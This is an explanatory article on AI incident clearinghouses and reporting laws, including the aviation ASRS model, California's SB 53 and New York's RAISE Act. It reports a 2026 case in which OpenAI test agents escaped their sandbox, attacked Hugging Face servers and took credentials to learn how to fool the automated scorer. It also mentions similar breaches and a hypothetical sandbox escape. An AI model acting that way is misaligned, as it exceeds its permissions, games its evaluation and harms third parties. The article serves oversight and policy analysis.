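# Government-run and international clearinghouses for AI incident reports

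## What an AI incident clearinghouse is and why governments are asked to run one

An AI incident clearinghouse receives reports of AI incidents from many sources, checks and combines them, and shares what it learns with AI developers, regulators, businesses that use AI, or the public. Several research and advocacy groups want a government agency or an international body to run one. The idea is recent. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found no concerted effort in US policy to document and compile AI incidents. Since then, California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some developers to report incidents, and the US federal government has opened its own reporting channel.

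### Terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction caused harm. This wording follows the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the definition, which covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The OECD defines a hazard as any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

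Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. This is an incident if a patient takes that dose and falls ill, and a near miss if a pharmacist notices the error first. The software fault that makes such errors likely is a hazard, even before anyone uses the chatbot.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses, events that nearly caused harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and found that the OECD and the EU AI Act count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses. The working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also covers both. The choice of definition determines which events a receiving body (the agency to which reports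 go) will hear about.

A clearinghouse differs from three institutions that people sometimes confuse with it. A news-based tracker gathers what journalists and volunteers have found and cannot demand more. An investigation board, such as the one that examines plane crashes in the United States, sends experts to establish the cause of a single serious event. A clearinghouse handles many reports in less depth and looks for patterns across them, though it may pass a serious case to investigators. An emergency hotline, by contrast, exists to get help sent quickly. California's law reflects this difference in its reporting deadlines, which are 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury and 15 days for other reportable events.

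Reports also differ in whether the law requires them. California, for example, makes reports mandatory for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary report comes from someone with no legal duty to file, such as a reader who sends a case to the AI Incident Database. Either kind of report can be confidential. The pharmacist's report is confidential if she gives the regulator her name and the regulator keeps it from the hospital and the chatbot's maker. It is anonymous if she uses a web form that doesn't ask for her name, but then nobody can call her back with questions.

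### What public trackers miss

Public records of AI incidents depend largely on what others choose to publish or submit. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor scans reputable media, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and encourages them with a leaderboard of contributors. These methods work tolerably when a chatbot misleads a customer or a car hits a pedestrian, but badly for failures during training or internal testing, which may have no witnesses outside the company.

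Even when the public can see a failure, the developer usually holds the evidence of its cause. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Only OpenAI could connect the flattery to particular changes in training, and Ezell and colleagues point out that even the company could offer only a hypothesis. They argue that investigators of AI agents (systems that act on their own to carry out tasks, for instance by browsing or running code) need activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. Existing databases rarely contain an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, because it is sensitive and contributors share information voluntarily.

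METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, would go further and let investigators search training data for earlier occurrences of the same behaviour, The Decoder reported. It also sees value in experiments that remove part of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. Outsiders would need the developer's help to do either.

Developers do not see everything either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of cases. Production incidents are not the same as harms to people, so the figure is a rough guide at best, but developers can miss harms too, because some are so diffuse that only the people who suffer them can report them. Combining sources helps because the developer has the logs, the user or victim knows what happened outside the system, and neither set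 of records is much use alone.

### What a government can and cannot add

Developers already pool some information without a government. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only national security and public safety, and the institute could not establish how the companies apply it.

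A government can require companies to report incidents by a deadline and penalize those that don't, so that they have to disclose embarrassing failures as well as the ones they would have discussed anyway. It can also address developers' reluctance to disclose facts that may be used against them in court. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends a safe harbor, a legal provision that protects companies from liability arising from their participation. Companies cannot give one another that protection against third parties. Legislators can also extend similar protection to employees who report.

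A government agency with secure systems and vetted staff can also hold material that should not be made public, such as the details of a flaw that the supplier has not yet fixed. A regulator can then use the reports to order a correction, warn other operators or write a standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) argues for a federal hub largely because even voluntary reports would give the US government data on which to base standards.

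None of this enables anyone to notice a failure. A developer can report only the failures it knows about, and it may know of very few when its model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. For this reason, Matias and Zhang (2026) recommend in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. They add that no standards yet exist for AI incident reports or for the analysis that should follow. An agency also needs people to read the reports. Sidhu and colleagues stress that collecting them does not by itself produce learning or lower risk.

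### The Hugging Face incident

Much of the present urgency behind these proposals comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it left off safeguards that its public products have, and it kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to block internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks set up an unauthorised message board, got onto the internet and began attacking other companies' systems to get a passing score.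 A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. They also used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

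Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alarms. Its staff then used AI to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 actions. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company identified the attacker as an autonomous AI system but said it did not know which model the system used.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
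|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | That team |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server, takes it offline and reports the flaw to the software's supplier, JFrog | OpenAI's security staff; JFrog, about the flaw |
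| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach and says it has reported it to law enforcement | The public, without a culprit |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Neither company yet sees the link |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and OpenAI tells Hugging Face of its likely role | Both companies |
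| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI (2026) announced that its own security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate for OpenAI's network, but the discovery came three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach publicly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted the five days between the two public statements and predicted questions about liability and disclosure standards.

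The match was simple to make. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Because each company held part of the information, a receiving body with both OpenAI's June and July alerts and Hugging Face's report might have seen the connection sooner. This is speculation, and it assumes that OpenAI would have filed alerts whose importance it had missed. The leaders who handled the trouble of 5 July did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

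Outsiders learned further details slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July executives at other AI companies were demanding details, and that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. In late July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish whether or when Hugging Face had told the FBI, which declined to comment.

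OpenAI's report appeared on 26 August, along with an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The reviewers had unusual access, including some 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. In July OpenAI had said the models were intent on stealing the test's solutions. The reviewers found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some 700 of the about 1,200 agents that used the message board joined in. A clearinghouse that did not update its record after the July account would have listed the wrong motive.

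The review was limited to six days' work by three people at OpenAI's premises. Its remit excluded the earlier events in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies (METR, 2026). Any explanation of why the warnings of May and June had no effect therefore depends on OpenAI's own account, and its internal review of that question was still under way in August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also found that the company had left out the instructions it gave the agents.

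Similar events then came to light elsewhere. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) describe how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and how OpenAI waited a month before notifying the Australian government through a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked about it. Anthropic published a report on breakouts by its own models. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, attributes public knowledge of such cases to independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI developers and the companies their agents had breached. It treats this as a sign of gaps in existing reporting laws.

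It is hard to say whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported, or to whom. California's officials said that it fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, though Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether the law required this, and the US federal guidance that defines a "control incident" dates only from October. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, JFrog heard about a flaw in its software, and OpenAI notified the owners of the other affected services directly. Matias and Zhang observe that once the breach was known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, including some that nobody had previously discovered. Those firms might have started looking in late May if anyone had been in a position to tell them what OpenAI's team had seen.

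## Voluntary, mandatory and hybrid designs for a national clearinghouse

A national clearinghouse can collect voluntary reports, mandatory reports, or both. Reports of near misses are the hardest to obtain under any of these designs, because companies have little reason to volunteer them and a law that counts only actual harm does not require them.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim identify seven design choices, one of which is whether to make reporting mandatory. The table applies each choice to the case of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

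| Choice | Options | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Warn other developers, or penalize OpenAI |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | OpenAI, the staff who saw the message board, or Hugging Face |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | A misbehaving model (safety) broke into servers (security) |
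| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | The leaky sandbox, the escape that staff saw in May, or the July breach |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Whether OpenAI may keep quiet |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Whether other companies learn that the report came from OpenAI |
| Action after the report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A warning to other developers, or an inspection of OpenAI's sandbox |

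The list comes from nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim picked industries with well-established reporting, built the framework from the literature on them and on AI governance, and then used it to classify selected reporting systems. This method can show which choices tend to go together, but not how much reporting improves safety, because the study includes no industry without reporting for comparison and Wei and Heim did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis.

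Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes, so an industry that wants both may need separate systems. Regulators usually receive mandatory reports, while agencies with no power to punish tend to run voluntary systems. Near misses are common and matter mainly for learning. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm.

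### A voluntary hub

In *Message Incoming*, a 2024 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues asked Congress to create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. Companies, researchers, civil society groups and members of the public could report hazards as well as incidents. The hub would probably belong to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards but does not regulate companies.

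The reporting form would allow detailed answers but require little information, so that a company worried about trade secrets could still file a report. Reporters could give their names to the hub's staff and nobody else. To encourage sharing, the hub would give a company earlier or fuller access to other contributors' reports if it let them see a redacted version of its own. Croxton and colleagues estimate the cost at $10–25 million a year, compared with the $73.9 million that a mandatory federal programme for cyber incidents received in fiscal year 2024.

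Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed the same hub in January 2025. David Robusto worked on both memos, so they amount to one proposal. The later memo emphasizes legislation more, because it could guarantee confidentiality and assure reporters that the hub will last. Both memos also call for employees who report dangers to be legally protected from retaliation.

A voluntary hub can receive reports of events that no legislator thought to list. But people will report only what they recognise as worth reporting, and OpenAI would probably have sent nothing about the escape in May.

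### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Both memos take the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system's origins to a near miss in 1974. A United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport in Virginia misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the details to other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountaintop, killing everyone on board.

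The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in April 1975 but soon decided that another agency should receive the reports. Pilots who have broken a rule are unlikely to report it to the agency that can suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, has run the system since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

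A pilot who strays onto the wrong taxiway can report it to NASA on paper or online, with her name and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look first for crimes and accidents. NASA sends those reports, with names attached, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department (for crimes) or the accident investigators (for accidents). For any other report, an analyst may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the strip to her as proof that she filed, and keeps no copy.

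Analysts also delete anything else that could identify her or others involved, including company names, according to a NASA presentation (2021). They merge separate reports of the same event into one record, and NASA destroys the originals once that record is finished. The report is therefore confidential while NASA holds the strip and anonymous afterwards.

If a report describes a hazard, NASA can send a de-identified alert to whoever has the authority to fix it before this process finishes. It issues alert bulletins for urgent matters and "For Your Information" notices for lesser ones, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. NASA can't order anyone to act, but after a notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X that crews might miss in bad weather.

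The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections for a pilot who reports a violation. The FAA will not use her report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. If it learns of the violation from someone else, it may still record a violation but will not fine her or suspend her licence. This waiver of penalties applies only if she filed within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents, and the waiver also excludes cases that reveal a lack of qualification or competence.

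The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the data. Sorting the reports takes experienced people, and NASA's analysts have more than 600 years of aviation work between them. The totals don't reliably show how common a hazard is, because pilots file partly to protect themselves. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

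### Duties to report

A legal duty produces reports from companies that would rather not send them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that mandatory reports from device manufacturers make up 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. They also cite a study by Kesari finding that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. This is some of the best evidence that a duty can change behaviour as well as produce reports, though it concerns data breaches, which are easier to define than AI incidents.

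Companies exploit loose definitions to avoid reporting. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves also took the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Carmakers facing vague rules on safety defects denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed.

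Legislators often limit mandatory reporting to serious events and set deadlines by severity. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the EU AI Act's deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. Companies can meet short deadlines if the first report can be incomplete. The government then learns of the event in time to respond, and the company can establish the cause later.

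GovAI wants duties to reach further. Its brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations:

- make near misses reportable;
- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
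- pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports;
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have covered the escape OpenAI's staff saw in May, provided the company recognised it as a near miss. With better attribution, Hugging Face might have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it. The recommendation on shared lessons addresses a gap in the EU's rules, which do not require developers to routinely share what they learn.

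Each extension of a reporting duty means more work for the company and the receiving body. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how far the duty should go and how to support voluntary reporting of everything else. They also find no agreement on what a report is for. A report meant to explain the cause of a failure needs technical detail that a company may not have for weeks, whereas one that only flags an event for investigation can be a few lines long. There is also no rule for counting incidents, so a database could record a fault that appears in a thousand copies of a model as one incident or as a thousand.

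### Combining duties with voluntary reports

Dixon and Frase propose a hybrid system for the United States. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, professionals and others could voluntarily report incidents that the requirement doesn't cover, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a simple, separate channel. They base this proposal on experience in other sectors. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government came to rely less on voluntary standards and more on mandates. In transport, investigation boards turned individual accidents into safety measures, and Dixon and Frase want a similar independent agency for AI.

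In a "federated" scheme, a single authority sets minimum requirements, and various agencies or private bodies adapt them to their own fields. US cybersecurity is an example of the alternative. Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. A single place to submit reports can also help. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency.

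The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts prepared at the governor's request and published in June 2025, also recommended a hybrid, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. It called for an adverse event reporting system like those that health regulators use to track the side effects of medicines.

Users may not report problems to the government, however. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had trouble with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency. A public channel will therefore miss most complaints unless AI companies pass on the ones they receive.

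European aviation has used a hybrid reporting system since November 2015. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance staff and others to report listed events within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has up to 72 hours to inform the authorities. Anyone can report anything else through a voluntary channel.

In return for this duty, the person who reports gets protection. Databases should not contain names, and employers should not punish staff for honest mistakes revealed by a report. States should not normally start proceedings over an unintended breach if they learned of it only through a report. The regulation calls this a "just culture". The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and victims keep their right to sue under national law. If a colleague's report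 mentions someone who had a duty to report the same event and deliberately did not, that person also loses the protection.

The European Commission's review of *the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) found that reports rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. Accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the rules took effect. The Commission thought the rules had probably helped, but it could not separate their effect from that of other safety measures.

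The review also found problems that a reporting system for AI incidents would probably share. Even without names, readers could work out who was involved in an event at a small organisation. Eleven member states had failed to appoint the body meant to enforce the protection of reporters. Some authorities spent so much effort collecting reports that they had little time to analyse them. Most national databases did not distinguish mandatory from voluntary reports, so the Commission could not tell how well people were complying with the duty to report. An AI clearinghouse could avoid the last problem by recording the legal basis of every report.

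### Safe harbors for companies

Under a safe harbor, an authority gives up some of its power to punish in exchange for information it would not otherwise have. This works if the reporter fears something the authority controls and the authority would rarely have found out without the report. Both are true of a pilot who ends up on the wrong taxiway. She mainly fears for her licence, which the FAA controls, and often nobody else will report her mistake.

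A US regulator can't encourage a large AI company to report by sparing its licence, as it can with a pilot, because the company has no equivalent licence. The company mainly fears lawsuits, lost customers and competitors learning its secrets. The body that receives reports can promise confidentiality, but only legislators can limit what a court may see or whom a victim may sue. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if their reports were safe from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. But the same protection may leave a victim, who had no say in the arrangement, without the evidence to prove a claim.

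The proposed AI hub also offers less protection than NASA does to those who submit reports. Croxton and colleagues would let its staff share reports with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to minimise retribution against organisations that volunteered them. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for reports, and NASA will not supply them unless they concern accidents or crimes.

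The limits on pilots' immunity would suit AI companies poorly. A developer that runs thousands of agents could easily have two violations within five years, and would lose its protection just as its reports became most useful. The requirement that a violation be inadvertent is also hard to apply. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone, but it did choose to run them without some of its usual safeguards. The escape in May might have qualified for ASRS-style immunity, but the July breach would probably have been excluded as an accident or a possible crime.

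The Federal Railroad Administration set up a voluntary programme modelled on the ASRS, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because competition makes them secretive and the industry has almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. If a government were as friendly with AI companies as the FAA is with airlines, the relationship might also look like regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees.

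Developers accept the general idea of incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats timely notification of the right people as necessary for managing serious risks in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). IAPS has suggested that developers pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith. This could keep members reporting honestly, but a company that expects embarrassing incidents can decline to join.

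The bargain transfers better to employees of AI companies. Like pilots, engineers see problems firsthand and could lose their jobs for reporting them. The EU's aviation rules define a reporter as a natural person, which excludes companies. An AI law based on this model could require engineers to report certain events and forbid their employers from retaliating. It would have to address confidentiality agreements, and teams so small that any accurate account of an event would reveal who wrote it.

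### One near miss under three designs

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills on its own computers. The agent gets out of its sandbox and tries three stolen passwords on a hospital's server, but none of them work. An engineer notices the traffic and stops the test. The company tells its managers that staff intervened promptly, but the engineer knows that the agent had been outside the sandbox for nine hours.

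Under a voluntary design, the company may well file nothing. Its lawyers might point out that a person who tried stolen passwords could be committing a crime, and that promises of immunity usually exclude crimes. If the engineer files a confidential report herself, the record will contain her account of the escape and the nine hours, along with her best guess at the cause. The hub can phone her with questions but can't demand the company's logs. The hospital has no reason to report three failed logins among the thousands it sees.

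A mandatory system that covers only actual harm would record nothing. If the law also covered near misses during internal testing, as GovAI recommends, the company would have to send a first notice with the date, the model and what the agent did. A later report would give the cause and the planned fix. This record would be more technical than the engineer's, and it would probably arrive even if she kept quiet. It would also repeat the claim that staff intervened promptly, which the receiving body would have no reason to doubt.

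A hybrid system could receive both accounts. Its staff would merge them into one record, as NASA does, and see that the accounts disagree about the timing. The staff could also send hospitals a de-identified warning and ask them to check their logins for that night. A hospital might find the three attempts, or others that the developer had missed.

Asking the company about the disagreement over timing could expose the engineer. If only two people were on duty, the company could tell from a question about the nine hours who had reported them. The receiving body could instead ask for the complete logs of the test, as it might after any notice of this kind, and work out the timing from those. Under a rule like the FAA's, it could not use the engineer's report to penalize the company, but it could use logs obtained independently of her report. The law would have to give the receiving body a right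 to the logs and require the developer to keep them.

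## Mandatory reports to state agencies in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws define a reportable event mainly by the harm it causes, so developers don't have to report most near misses.

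### What California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires all frontier developers to report incidents. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of the law's other duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates.

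In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI counted just two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as a large frontier developer.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out four kinds of critical safety incident in its analysis of the bill:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
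- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading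 the control of its developer or user.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, which makes it the closest thing in SB 53 to a duty to report near misses. According to the committee's analysis, legislators responded to opponents of earlier drafts partly by limiting certain categories to incidents that result in harm. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

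### What happens to a report in California

Suppose a frontier model that directs warehouse robots does not stop when ordered to, and a robot breaks a worker's arm. This is a loss of control that causes bodily injury. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. If the developer discovers it on 1 March, the report is due by 16 March.

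Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires only four items in the report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The list does not include the cause, the model's logs or a plan to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

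If the robots are still running and could kill someone, the developer must tell an authority suited to the danger, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The 15-day rule covers any critical safety incident, so the developer presumably must also report urgent cases to the Office of Emergency Services, though possibly two weeks after telling the police.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. An injured warehouse worker can file a report, but might struggle to explain why the event qualifies, since that depends partly on how much computing power was used to train the model.

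An engineer at the developer who reasonably believes that the company failed to report the injury can tell the state attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that neither protection covers contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. It also considers the state's $10,000 fine for retaliation too small to deter a company with revenues above $500 million, though an employee can sue as well.

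The law exempts these reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist who asks for the warehouse report will not get it. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, such as the one that regulates workplace safety. Before sending it, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that even legislators may receive redacted copies.

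That list of recipients does not include other AI developers or businesses that use similar robots, and the law does not require anyone to warn them. Unlike a full clearinghouse, the office therefore has no clear instruction to share lessons with the people who could use them.

The office will do so mainly through an annual report to the Legislature and the governor, starting on 1 January 2027. The report will contain anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents the office has reviewed, excluding anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California lists the first edition in its register of reports that agencies must submit to the Legislature.

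That edition may also give the first official count of incidents. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, who runs the office's Homeland Security Division, replied that it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents but gave no number, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

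### Confidential summaries of internal risks

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the office about.

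Only staff with a specific need to know may read reports about internal use, and the public cannot request the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments.

The summaries could alert the state to a danger before it causes an incident. Snow told the hearing that the summaries would help his staff find patterns of risk that attackers might exploit. But a summary can contain only what the developer has noticed and assessed. A summary OpenAI wrote in June would probably have left out the agents' message board, because the company had missed its importance.

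### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

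The amendments made New York's law similar to California's. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the original bill banned companies from releasing unsafe models, whereas the final version requires only a warning in their safety plans. New York's definition of a critical safety incident, which appears in part in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, matches California's on loss of control and deception. The two laws also use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

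New York requires a frontier developer to report an incident within 72 hours. Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described this period, under the original bill, as starting when the company determines that an incident has occurred. California's reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident. The difference could matter because a company may know for some time that something went wrong before it decides that the event meets the legal definition.

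New York's shorter deadline does little to speed up reporting if a developer can delay the decision that starts it. In the warehouse case, a developer that reached this decision on 1 March would have to report in New York by 4 March, 12 days before California's deadline. If its lawyers took until 14 March to decide, the New York report would be due on 17 March, a day after California's.

In New York, reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who became a deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

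The office can write rules to implement the Act, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as one of the law's main features, alongside the duties on developers. Rules could, for example, specify how quickly a company must decide whether an event qualifies. The office has started with registration, opening the RAISE Portal on 10 November. Large frontier developers must register there by 1 January 2027. A week later the state attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

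New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law, as the news site Bot Mutiny explained in *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Other states might still see them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share confidential safety reports with other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

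| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
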